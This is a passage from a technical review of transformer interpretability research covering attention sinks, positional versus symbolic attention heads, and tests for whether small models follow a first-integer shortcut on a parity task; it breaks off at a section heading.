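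Random strings rarely produce such a vote, because their 0s and 1s mostly cancel out. At 1,001 tokens, the model with $c = 4$ puts only 5% of its weight on the first symbol but would still be right on about 96% of random strings. A model that had learned only the advantage it needed for ten symbols, about $c = 2.3$, would put 1% of its weight on the first symbol and be right on about 62%. So a positional rule can determine most answers even when the first symbol's weight looks negligible.

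Chiang and Cholak also built a two-layer model by hand in which the values at the other positions are exactly zero. Its attention weight on the first symbol shrinks in the same way, but the other positions contribute nothing that could outweigh that symbol, and the model classified strings of up to 1,000 symbols without error. They think training is unlikely to produce this solution, because embeddings start as random numbers and the values at the other positions will almost never be exactly zero.

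They multiply every attention score by $\ln n$ to fix this. An advantage of $c = 1$ then becomes $\ln n$, and the weight on the first symbol becomes $n/(2n-1)$, which is always above one half. With this change, models trained at every length reached perfect accuracy on the 1,000-symbol strings. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, it also raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the researchers trained on short sentences and tested on long ones. It made no significant difference when training and test lengths matched.

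Comparing $p_0$ across checkpoints requires inputs of the same length, because a fall may otherwise reflect longer inputs. Chou and Hoang's lists always contain five integers, so dilution can't explain the fall in $p_0$ in their models.

### How heads become positional or symbolic

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, tracked two scores that apply to any position, not only the first. When tokens swap positions, a head has a high positional score if its attention weights stay in place and a high symbolic score if the weights move with the tokens. They trained one 12-layer transformer, with a single head per layer and rotary encoding, on each of two tasks.

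In the number task, the last token is a number that indicates how many places to move back. If the model lands on another number, it moves again, and it outputs the first letter it reaches. In the sequence

b d a c 3 2 1

it moves back one place to the 2 and then two places to the c. The letter task has the same chain of steps but uses names instead of distances. In the sequence

c4 a7 fa gf

the last token's second letter leads to the token starting with f, whose second letter leads to a7. The training data for both tasks required between one and four steps.

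At the start of training, both scores were high in every layer, but this isn't evidence that the heads had learned anything. A freshly initialised head spreads its attention almost evenly, and when all the weights are equal, swapping two tokens leaves the pattern unchanged. This is consistent with both a positional rule, where the weights stay in place, and a symbolic rule, where they move with the tokens. Urrutia and colleagues confirmed this with the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly a head spreads them and was high at the start. A high positional score is therefore evidence of a positional rule only if the symbolic score is low.

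As training went on, one of each head's two scores stayed high and the other fell. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, each head in both models was purely positional or purely symbolic. The number task required both types, because positional heads did the counting and symbolic heads carried the result to the last layer. The letter task required only symbolic heads.

In the number task, positional heads appeared in stages, and the model learned to solve one-step problems first, then those with two, three and four steps. In the letter task, the model learned all four types at nearly the same time, when the symbolic head in the last layer appeared. This fits the mechanism that Urrutia and colleagues describe, in which each additional move back needs another positional head. But each task had only one trained model, and the order and timing could differ between random seeds, as they did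 in Chou and Hoang's experiments.

The two solutions also differed on long inputs. Both models trained on sequences of 17 tokens. When the researchers lengthened the test sequences with tokens the models could ignore, accuracy on the letter task stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, while the model trained on the number task barely worked beyond the training length.

Dilution affects both solutions, so Urrutia and colleagues looked for a difference in the scores themselves. They analysed the gap between a head's highest and second-highest score in idealised one-layer models with a single rotation speed. A positional head finds the right distance because its key and query line up after the rotation. But angles repeat after a full turn, and the more distances there are, the closer some wrong distance comes to the right angle. If the circle is divided into $n$ equal arcs, at least two of any $n+1$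 angles must share an arc, which puts them within $2\pi/n$ of each other. The gap is therefore at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ if the highest possible score is 1.

For the symbolic head, the gap depends mainly on how far apart the letters' own angles are. With eight letters and a slow rotation like one from the trained letter model, the upper bound falls only from 0.26 at 17 tokens to 0.13 at 100. The bound for the positional head falls from 0.07 to 0.002 over the same range. These bounds apply to simplified models, but the trained models' accuracy declined in a similar pattern. The positional head's score advantage shrinks as the number of tokens grows, whereas Chiang and Cholak's head kept its advantage and lost attention weight only because there were more tokens.

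### Attention during a loss plateau

A model's attention can change well before its answers do. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on tasks where the loss stays almost flat for a while and then drops suddenly. In their main task, the model receives 16 numbers and produces 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first number, and each later output is the remainder when the sum of two neighbouring numbers is divided by 17.

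During the plateau, the model already copied the first number correctly but got most of the sums wrong. Copying the first number is the correct rule for the first output, and it was the easiest part of the task to learn. In a variant where every output was a copy of the first number, the loss had no noticeable plateau. This supports the idea that small transformers learn first-element rules quickly, although none of these tasks included a shortcut that conflicted with the right answer.

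Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the numbers each output depends on. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. It was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. Most of their models used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and can produce negative weights, so they calculated the share from absolute values. The loss also dropped abruptly in a model with softmax attention, after a longer plateau.

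Gopalani and Hu then changed the model's attention during training. Multiplying the attention to the right positions by 10 made the model solve the task sooner, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. They also started a model with the attention pattern of a fully trained one and trained only the remaining parts. This model learned quickly, without a significant plateau. Starting with a fully trained feed-forward part gave no such benefit. Slow learning of the attention pattern was therefore a cause of the plateau in this task.

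Chou and Hoang measured attention but did not run an intervention of this kind. One could scale the weight on the first integer up or down after the model has learned the shortcut, continue training, and count how many seeds generalise. If this weight hinders generalisation, more seeds should generalise when it is scaled down.

### What the last checkpoint can hide

Two models that have both learned the sum rule could finish training with the same accuracy and attention patterns, including a $p_0$ of about 0.2. One may have reached this $p_0$ directly from near-uniform attention, while the other may have spent thousands of epochs answering from the first integer. The last checkpoint can show whether a model depends on the shortcut now, but not whether it ever did. Any claim that a shortcut helped a model learn the true rule depends on whether the model used the shortcut earlier in training.

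Some runs generalise and then fall back to near-shortcut performance. At the last checkpoint, they would look much like runs that had never found the sum rule.

More checkpoints help only if they come at the right times. Chou and Hoang logged accuracy every 100 epochs but saved checkpoints whenever accuracy on the anti-shortcut set changed by 10 percentage points. This schedule captures sudden changes in behaviour well, but a model that follows the shortcut can stay near 0% accuracy on that set for thousands of epochs. If its attention shifts gradually during that time, as attention did on Gopalani and Hu's plateaus, few or no checkpoints will record the shift. The schedule also saves more checkpoints for runs whose accuracy changes a lot, which gives those runs more chances of a high peak. Checkpoints at regular intervals would avoid both problems.

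## When is strong attention to the first token not a shortcut?

A head can put most of its weight on the first token and pass on almost nothing from it. A token that receives attention in this way is called an attention sink. In large language models the sink is usually the first token, and sinks also form in single-layer transformers. In both, the weight on the first token grows during training, so a rising $p_0$ doesn't necessarily mean the model is learning a shortcut.

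### A head with nothing to fetch

The usual explanation is that a head can't give every token a weight of zero, because softmax weights are positive and sum to 1. Even when nothing in the input is useful, the head adds a weighted average of the value vectors to the residual stream. This does the least harm when nearly all the weight is on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose the positional head in the worked parity example assigned its score of 4 to START, whose value is 0, instead of to the first integer. START then gets about 90% of the weight, and each of the other six tokens gets 1.65%. For the list 7, 4, 12, 3, 9, the head's output falls from 0.901 to 0.0165, and replacing the 9 with an 8 only changes it to −0.0165. The attention is as concentrated as before, but the head now contributes very little.

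*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives far more attention than others but carries little information. High attention alone isn't enough. Examples include the marker at the beginning of a language model's input, the separator markers in the older language model BERT, and background patches in image models.

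The survey also counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds a threshold, such as 1,000 times the average. This criterion covers only half of the definition because it ignores the values. Like the selectivity threshold for heads, it also can't work for short lists, because with seven tokens, none can receive more than seven times the average.

How much a head changes the residual stream depends on the length of the value vector as well as the attention weight. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, slightly less than a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 1. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes an example in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In the paper's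 example sentence, the marker had the shortest value vector of all the tokens and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

### Sinks in models of one to three layers

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, produced the same behaviour in a one-layer transformer with one head. They trained it on a task they call Bigram-Backcopy, which uses a vocabulary of 64 characters. Each sequence begins with a START token. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, according to how often each character follows the current one in Shakespeare. Three characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. After a trigger, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "r a t" continues with "a".

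The feed-forward part can predict what follows an ordinary character from that character alone, but copying after a trigger requires attention. In the trained model, the head attended to the preceding character when the current one was a trigger, and otherwise to START, which had the smallest value vector. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the head's output, predictions after triggers became worse than random guesses, but predictions after ordinary characters didn't change. They call the head active on triggers and dormant on ordinary characters.

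This model attended strongly to the first token without using a shortcut. START is the same in every sequence, so it can't help the model predict which character comes next. The model also solved both parts of the task as intended.

The timing is also relevant to anyone who tracks $p_0$. Both parts of the task were almost perfectly learned within 1,000 steps, yet the weight on START went on rising long after that, while its value vector went on shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model. Suppose the feed-forward part already predicts correctly after an ordinary character. START has an attention score of $\alpha$, and the $M$ other tokens have scores of 0. The weight that doesn't go to START is then

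$$\frac{M}{e^{\alpha}+M} \approx M e^{-\alpha}$$

when $\alpha$ is large. Anything the head brings in with this weight disturbs a prediction that was already right. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the disturbance, so the gradient on $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\alpha}$:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac12 \ln t + \text{constant}.$$

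The score keeps rising, but increasingly slowly. Each tenfold increase in training adds 1.15 to it and divides the weight on the other tokens by about 3.2. In the trained one-layer model, the score grew roughly this way between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then faster, and levelled off around step 100,000.

As START gains weight, its own value also disturbs the prediction. Training removes the part of the value that favours some characters over others. The remaining part adds the same amount to every character's score, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities. With 64 characters and random starting weights, this leaves a vector about one eighth as long as the original. A smaller value makes attention to START less harmful, and more attention to START increases the pressure to shrink its value, so the two changes reinforce each other. The theory doesn't prove that a sink has to form, because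 it also allows stable solutions in which START's attention score stays low and its value cancels out what the other tokens contribute. Still, the trained models tended to end with a high attention score for START.

Experiments that replace the softmax give more direct evidence. Guo and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. The model learned both parts of the task within about 200 steps, and no sink formed. Gu and colleagues prevented sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters by using a sigmoid instead of the softmax.

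In large models, the sink token's vector in the residual stream is often many times longer than other tokens' vectors, which makes sinks easy to spot. This sign can be missing in small models. On the Bigram-Backcopy task, START's vector grew unusually long only in models with three or more layers. In a three-layer model, training with plain gradient descent instead of the Adam optimiser eliminated this extra length but not the sink.

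Small size therefore doesn't rule out sinks, though the parity task may make them less likely to form. The Bigram-Backcopy head is useful after some characters and harmful after others, so the model needs a way to turn it off part of the time. A head that is useless on every input doesn't need a sink, because its value and output weights can shrink to zero, and Chou and Hoang's weight decay encourages this. Their models give one answer per list, so it isn't obvious that any head needs to contribute on some lists and not on others.

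### Limiting how far information spreads

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks could be useful in large models because attention to a sink slows the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and with many layers or a long input, the tokens' vectors can become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart.

Their argument uses a bound on how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers. Apart from a constant factor for each layer, the bound is

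$$\sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)} ,$$

where a path is a route from token to token through the layers, and $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight on its step in layer $\ell$, summed over heads, plus a fixed term if the path stays where it is. Take one head per layer and seven visible tokens. With uniform attention, each weight is 1/7, and a path with two steps between tokens contributes $(1/7)^2$, or about 0.02. If a sink takes 90% of the weight, each of the other six tokens gets 1/60, and the same path contributes about 0.0003, over 70 times less.

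To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in an input to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how much every token's vector changed in each layer, with and without the beginning-of-sequence marker. Without the marker, the attention maps became much smoother and the change spread much further.

This fits their account, but Gemma normally has the marker at the start of its input. Removing it takes away the sink but also makes the input unfamiliar, which could itself make the model's vectors less stable. The account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and with longer training contexts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions and found that about 80% of heads form strong sinks in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. By the same reasoning, a model with two layers and seven tokens has little mixing to limit. The sinks in the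 one-layer Bigram-Backcopy model are easier to explain by the head's need to be inactive after most characters.

### How GPT-2 produces its sink

A reason for sinks doesn't explain how a model makes every position attend to the first one. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned constant $b_Q$, the query bias, to every query in a head. The dot product of query and key then has two parts:

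$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot W_K x_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q \cdot W_K x_j .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the querying position $i$, so it changes the score of position $j$ by the same amount for every query. (GPT-2's keys have a bias too, but it adds the same amount to every score from a given query, so the softmax cancels it.) This term is exceptionally large for the first position. The first layer's feed-forward part turns the first position's embedding into a vector with three coordinates that are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, and the key matrix maps those coordinates onto the direction of the query bias.

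Ran-Milo and colleagues disrupted each part of this pathway on 300 inputs of 40 tokens, taken from ordinary text, mathematics and code. They measured the average weight on the first position in layers 4 to 11, counting only queries from the second half of the input.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| All feed-forward parts skipped | 0.283 |
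| Key weights for the three huge coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |
| First position given the second position's embedding | 0.017 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |

Replacing the first position's embedding removed the sink completely, judged against the average of 0.034 that uniform attention would give that position here. Removing the token's identity had almost no effect. A sink in GPT-2 is therefore a positional pattern, and a test that only checks whether attention stays in place when tokens move wouldn't distinguish it from a positional shortcut. A small transformer with learned position embeddings, query biases and feed-forward parts has everything this mechanism requires.

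Other models produce sinks by other means. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that many language models have no query bias, and that researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward layers and in others without any position encoding. They cite earlier work for this and didn't test it themselves, but these findings suggest that removing one component is unlikely to prevent sinks in every architecture.

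In some models the attention sink depends on a specific token instead of a position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the beginning-of-sequence marker to position 8 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the most strongly attending head put an average weight of 0.92 on position 8. Replacing the marker at position 0 with an uncommon word reduced the highest weight there to below 0.05. In Mistral 7B the sink also moved with the marker. Qwen 2.5 has no such marker, and its sink was whichever token came first.

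### A constant signal for later layers

Some sinks may do more than give a head somewhere harmless to attend. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on the token there. Ruscio and colleagues found that when this token was a fixed marker, its vector at each layer they measured was identical across eight prompts. Heads that attend to the marker therefore add a nearly constant signal to later positions.

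A constant signal contains no information about the text, but it could help later layers compute token positions. For example, the uniform head whose output is $1/t$ encodes position only because its value on START is a nonzero constant. Ruscio and colleagues tested the role of the marker in a Llama model with three billion parameters. They removed the causal mask, so that only the position signal carried by the residual stream remained, and replaced the marker's embedding with that of a random token. The position signal at the first five query positions fell by 40%.

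Other results from the same study weaken the case. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing the 52 heads that attended most to the sink reduced the overall position signal by 8%, while zeroing 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. These sink heads don't seem to be the main carriers of the signal. Ruscio and colleagues also measured the signal in attention scores without connecting it to performance on any task.

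Qwen's sink is harder to distinguish from a shortcut because its first token varies between inputs, so the signal from it isn't constant. In two heads of Qwen's layer 5 that put nearly all their weight on the first token, the identity of that token explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of each head's output. A head can attend to the first token by default and still pass on which token it is. If a later layer learned to use that information to determine the answer, the sink would also be part of a first-token shortcut.

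### When sinks form during pretraining

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) used developers' published checkpoints to track how sinks formed in three language models, each with about a billion active parameters. Xu classified each head by where it attended in sequences of 256 mostly random tokens. Xu didn't use the values to classify heads, so a "first-token head" in this study is any head with a sink-like attention pattern.

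| Point in training | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens | 11% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | – | 0% | 4% |
| 80 billion | 46% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7% | 42% |
| 264 billion | – | 70% | – |
| Final checkpoint | 58% | 81% | 76% |

Xu writes that first-token heads make up 52% to 81% of heads in the final models, but the layer-by-layer counts for Pythia add up to 74 of 128 heads, or 58%. Pythia had no first-token heads at 1.1 billion training tokens. They first appeared at the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training, and their share then grew gradually. In OLMo, the share jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints.

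In OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads formed well before most heads became first-token heads. OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but half of its heads did not show sink-like attention until 264 billion. This order fits the idea that a head becomes dormant once the rest of the model can predict without it. In Xu's study, some heads lost their role in induction and became first-token heads, and ablation showed that they no longer contributed to the task. Rising attention to the first token can therefore mean that a head has stopped contributing.

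In these three models, no head in the first two layers was ever a first-token head, which Xu attributes to the architecture. This pattern doesn't hold for transformers in general. The sink on the Bigram-Backcopy task formed in the model's only layer, and Barbero and colleagues' apostrophe head is in the first layer of Gemma 7B, so a model with only two layers can still form sinks.

Guo and colleagues also examined value vectors, using checkpoints of the larger OLMo 7B. On one short prompt about the weather, the first token and the full stops together soon received over 90% of the attention in layer 24. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of these tokens shrank until they were much smaller than those of other tokens. OLMo 7B has no beginning-of-sequence marker, but the prompt's first token still acted as a sink.

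Xu also found that once a head became a first-token head, it remained one at every later checkpoint. In Chou and Hoang's first-integer task, by contrast, the average $p_0$ of the two-layer, two-head models had fallen from its peak by the time they generalised. One would expect this fall if the models were giving up a shortcut, so it is weak evidence against a sink. But Xu had only about ten checkpoints per model, and a small network that reorganises could start using a dormant head again, which would also reduce that head's attention to the sink.

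### Gating the attention output

If sinks form because heads need a way to contribute nothing, a different way of doing so should make them less common. One method is to multiply a head's output by a gate. With $x_i$ as the vector at position $i$, $o_i$ as the head's output there, and $\sigma$ as the sigmoid function, which returns values between 0 and 1, the gated output is

$$\tilde o_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot o_i ,$$

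where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors number by number. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, cite earlier work in which such gates reduced the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Kim and colleagues compared models with and without gates during training. Attention concentrated on the first token as the ungated models trained, and gates greatly reduced this growth. The result agrees with the ReLU experiment but doesn't single out one cause, because gates change the output and, as they also show, weaken the gradients that reach a sink token's value.

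They also examined what the gate removes in a gated version of the language model Qwen with about a billion parameters. They split each layer's attention output into patterns across token positions and compared those that closely matched the attention to sinks with those that didn't. The gate cut the raw size of both groups by about 95%. After they standardised the output to remove this overall shrinkage, the sink-like patterns kept 74% of their strength, compared with 94.5% for the others. The gate therefore weakens sink-like patterns more than the others, but this measurement describes the output, not where the heads attend.

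A gate removes one reason for a model to attend to the first token, which is to use it as a sink, but a shortcut would still be useful. In the parity task at $r = 0.9$, a gated model would still have to attend to the first integer to use its parity. If $p_0$ rose as high in gated models as in ungated ones, a sink would be a less likely explanation for the attention.

### What a rise in $p_0$ can mean

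A rising $p_0$ may reflect a shortcut, a sink or both. Chou and Hoang's balanced two-layer, two-head models offer a partial check, because they have the same architecture and input length as those trained at $r = 0.9$. Their $p_0$ peaked close to the value uniform attention would give, so neither the architecture nor the length produces a strong sink by itself. But none of these models learned the sum rule, and they might have formed sinks if they had. In the Bigram-Backcopy model and Xu's language models, sinks grew as useful behaviour developed or afterwards. Balanced models that do learn the sum rule, such as the ones trained on integers from 0 to 10, would be a better comparison.

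A START token makes it easier to tell the two apart, provided that its weight is shown separately from the first integer's. The table below shows three hypothetical heads. Each also gives a weight of 0.016 to each of the other four integers and to END. As in the worked example, odd integers have a value of +1, even integers −1, and START and END 0.

| Head | Weight on START | Weight on the first integer | Sum of the two | Does the first integer decide the output's sign? |
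|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.016 | 0.904 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Sink | 0.904 | 0.016 | 0.92 | No |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.92 | Yes |

A measure that combined START and the first integer would give 0.92 for all three heads. If we measured only the weight on START, we would miss the shortcut in the first head and the third would look like a sink. In the third head, the first integer has only 22% of the weight, but the other four integers have 6.4% between them, which is too little to outweigh it.

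Under a causal mask, START's vector is the same for every list at every layer, so attention to START cannot carry the first integer's parity. Without a causal mask, START's vector could pick up information from the list in the first layer, and a head in the second layer could read it. It would then be harder to dismiss attention to START as a sink.

If there is no START token, the first integer is the first token and could become the sink, as ordinary words do in Qwen. Its attention weight then can't show whether the head is using it as a sink or a shortcut. A head with a weight of 0.9 on the first integer contributes little if the integers' value vectors at that position are very short, but it can determine the answer if those vectors differ clearly between odd and even integers.

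## Which tests show that a head follows position and that the answer depends on it?

To show that a model uses a positional shortcut, we need evidence that a head chooses where to attend by position and that the answer depends on what the head fetches from there. Attention weights can reveal the first, but we can learn the second only by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. Evidence of the first isn't enough, because an attention sink can also stay on the same positions, as can a head that weights all five integers equally to compute their sum.

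### Swapping tokens

The positional and symbolic scores come from *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), which predates the paper on the number and letter tasks. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues define both behaviours by the attention scores from a given query. A head acts positionally on an input if the score at each place stays the same regardless of which earlier token is there, and symbolically if each token's score stays the same wherever the token is.

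To measure this in a trained model, they divide the input into blocks and average the attention weight in each block. They then swap two blocks and average again at the same places. Write $v = (d_1, d_2)$ for the averages before the swap and $v'$ for those after it. The positional score compares $v'$ with $v$, and the symbolic score compares $v'$ with the reversed pair $(d_2, d_1)$. Both use cosine similarity,

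$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two pairs of numbers have the same proportions.

Suppose a head gives the first block an average weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The table shows three possible results of the swap.

| Weights after the swap | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (the weights stay in place) | 1 | 0.47 |
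| 0.2 and 0.8 (the weights move with the tokens) | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The lower score in the first two rows is 0.47 rather than 0 because attention weights are never negative. A stronger contrast between the blocks allows a lower score. The head in the worked parity example gives the first integer a weight of 0.901 and the second 0.0165, and swapping these integers yields a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.04. The head in the last row of the table fits neither description, yet both of its scores are high, so a score of 0.86 means little by itself. Cosine similarity also ignores total weight, so a head that kept the same proportions between the two blocks but moved most of its attention to a third would still get a positional score of 1.

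A full measurement covers many swaps. Urrutia and colleagues count a swap more heavily when the two blocks have very different attention weights, because swapping blocks that get equal attention reveals nothing.

### The exclusion principle

A head can act both positionally and symbolically only if its attention is close to uniform. Suppose token A is at place 1 and token B is at place 2. If the head acts positionally, replacing A with B at place 1 leaves the score there unchanged. If it also acts symbolically, moving B from place 1 to place 2 leaves B's score unchanged. So A at place 1 and B at place 2 have the same score, and the same argument applies to every other pair.

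Urrutia and colleagues call this the positional-symbolic exclusion principle and prove a version of it for heads that fit the definitions only approximately:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \;\le\; D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}} .$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is the variance of the head's scores for the earlier tokens. $D_{\text{pos}}$ is the average squared change in the score at a position when another token takes that position, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ is the average squared change in a token's score when the token moves. If $D_{\text{pos}}$ and $D_{\text{sym}}$ are both small, the scores are nearly equal.

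The principle covers only the tokens the researcher swaps. In the parity task, the researcher would normally swap integers and leave START alone. A head might use START as a sink, with a weight of 0.904 on START and 0.016 on every other token. This head treats all five integers alike, so both of its scores would be 1, and it would look like a uniform head although nearly all its attention is on START.

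Urrutia and colleagues tested the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on prompts that list the favourite colours of 256 people and then ask about one of them. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the question was about the first person in the list, and positional behaviour became more common the later the person appeared. So the scores describe a head on particular inputs, and one list isn't enough to classify a head in a small model either.

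A model can have a reliably positional head without following a positional rule. In one task, the model has to look up the number attached to a given letter, wherever the pair appears. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a simple one-layer model with a positional head can't do this if no feed-forward network follows the head. With a feed-forward network, they could construct an exception, though an artificial one.

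### Splitting attention into position and content

The swap test shows how a head behaves on the inputs tried. For some heads, one can calculate the role of position directly from the weights. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, does this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where the vector at each position is just a token embedding plus a position embedding. As in Gross and colleagues' models, the attention score is then roughly a position part plus a content part, and the softmax turns these into factors that multiply:

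$$a_i = \frac{\text{pos}_i \cdot \text{content}(x_i)}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j \cdot \text{content}(x_j)} .$$

The values $\text{pos}_i$ sum to 1, and Gibson calls them the head's positional kernel. The kernel is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same.

In the variant of the worked parity head that adds 0.01 times the integer to each score, the kernel puts 90% of the weight on the first integer. The content factor ranges only from 1 for the integer 0 to 1.21 for the integer 19, so it can barely change the pattern. The first integer's weight is lowest, at 0.89, when it is 0 and the other four are all 19, and highest, at 0.92, when it is 19 and the others are all 0. These limits hold for all 3.2 million lists, which a swap test could establish only by trying them all.

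In GPT-2 the split is only approximate, because layer normalisation rescales each vector by an amount that depends on both the token and the position. Gibson compared the reconstructed attention with the real attention for six heads on 100 random web texts. The reconstruction typically put about 5% of the attention in the wrong place. Some kernels in this layer favoured the most recent tokens, some decayed slowly over a longer stretch, and some were close to uniform. Their shape hardly depended on the current token.

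The split is harder to make after the first layer, where each vector mixes several tokens, and Gibson leaves deeper layers to future work. With rotary encoding, the split may fail even in the first layer, because a head could favour one token over another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia language models, which use rotary encoding, didn't rule this out. The swap test doesn't require this split, so it is the better choice for the second layer of Chou and Hoang's models.

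### Changing or moving the first element

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on the first element is to replace that element and keep the rest of the input fixed. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) did this with reasoning models. It swapped the first word of a model's reasoning, for instance "First" for "Alright", kept the following text fixed and compared the model's predictions at each later position. Positions where the swap made more difference also attended more to the first token. This is a correlation and doesn't show that the first token affected the predictions through that attention.

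Replacement is a weak test in the parity task because a model that correctly adds all five integers should also change its answer when the first one changes from odd to even. The table shows what three rules would answer for the list 7, 4, 12, 3, 9 and for four altered versions.

| List | First-integer shortcut | Largest-integer shortcut | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 12, 3, 9 | odd | even | odd |
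| **8**, 4, 12, 3, 9 | even | even | even |
| 7, 4, 12, 3, **8** | odd | even | even |
| 7, 4, **13**, 3, 9 | odd | odd | even |
| **4, 7**, 12, 3, 9 | even | even | odd |

Replacing the first integer changes the answer under both the first-integer shortcut and the sum rule, so it can't separate them. Replacing the last integer can, because the shortcut doesn't use it. The sum doesn't depend on order, so if moving the first integer by swapping 7 and 4 changes the answer, the model is wrong on one of the two orderings. But a model that keeps the same answer hasn't necessarily learned the sum rule. It could be using the parity of the largest integer, which doesn't depend on order either.

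It would be sensible to run the replacement test at every position and report how often the answer changes. If every replacement switches an integer between odd and even, a model using the sum rule will change its answer 100% of the time at all five positions, whereas one using the first-integer shortcut will do so 100% of the time at the first position and 0% at the others. The test would also detect a model that used only the first two integers, which Chou and Hoang's anti-shortcut test could not distinguish from guessing because the model would get half of the lists right.

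*BatchParScale* (2026) suggests a similar test for a different task. Its model processes several copies of a sequence at once, with different tokens masked in each copy, so it can recover a masked token by attending to the same position in another copy. Some heads did attend to that position. Their attention to it was often stronger when the token there was not visible than when it was, which is hard to explain if the heads searched by content. According to the paper, a stronger causal test would be to shift one copy by a few tokens or insert copies that disagree. If recovery fails after a shift, the model was relying on alignment.

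Moving elements works less well when order matters to the task, because the move can also change the correct answer. A researcher then has to know the new answer before interpreting the model's response.

### Removing a head or blocking one token

Ablation tests whether the answer depends on a particular head, usually by zeroing the head's output. In the worked parity example, the model would then give every list the same answer, because the head's output would no longer vary. The model's accuracy would fall from 100% to about 50% on the shortcut-consistent lists and rise from 0% to about 50% on the anti-shortcut ones. The rise would show that the head had been causing errors, although the model still could not compute parity.

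Chou and Hoang saw a rise of this kind, 0.42 on average, when they zeroed attention in one-layer models stuck on the shortcut. This is evidence that the wrong answers depended on attention, but it doesn't show which integer the attention came from, because removing all attention would have much the same effect on any model that was nearly always wrong.

Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. Later parts of the model have never received a zero from that head and may behave strangely when they do. Replacing the head's output with its average over many lists is gentler because it keeps whatever the head adds regardless of the input. It also helps to zero random heads as a control, as Ruscio and colleagues did alongside the sink heads. Conversely, zeroing a head may have little effect because another head supplies the same information.

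A more precise intervention blocks attention to one token and leaves the rest of the head intact. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) did this in a ten-layer transformer that produced two-digit answers. It replaced the attention score from an output position to one input digit with $-10^9$, which makes the attention weight zero after the softmax. It blocked more and more layers, first from the bottom up and then from the top down, to find where the output positions needed access to that digit.

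Blocking a token can make the model answer correctly by luck, though, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight to the other tokens. If we block the first integer for the worked parity head, each of the other six tokens gets a weight of 1/6. On the anti-shortcut list 7, 4, 12, 3, 8, the head's output changes from 0.868 to −0.33, and the model correctly answers "even". But the head has only taken a majority vote among the other four integers, and that vote is right half the time over all anti-shortcut lists.

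### Copying activations between runs

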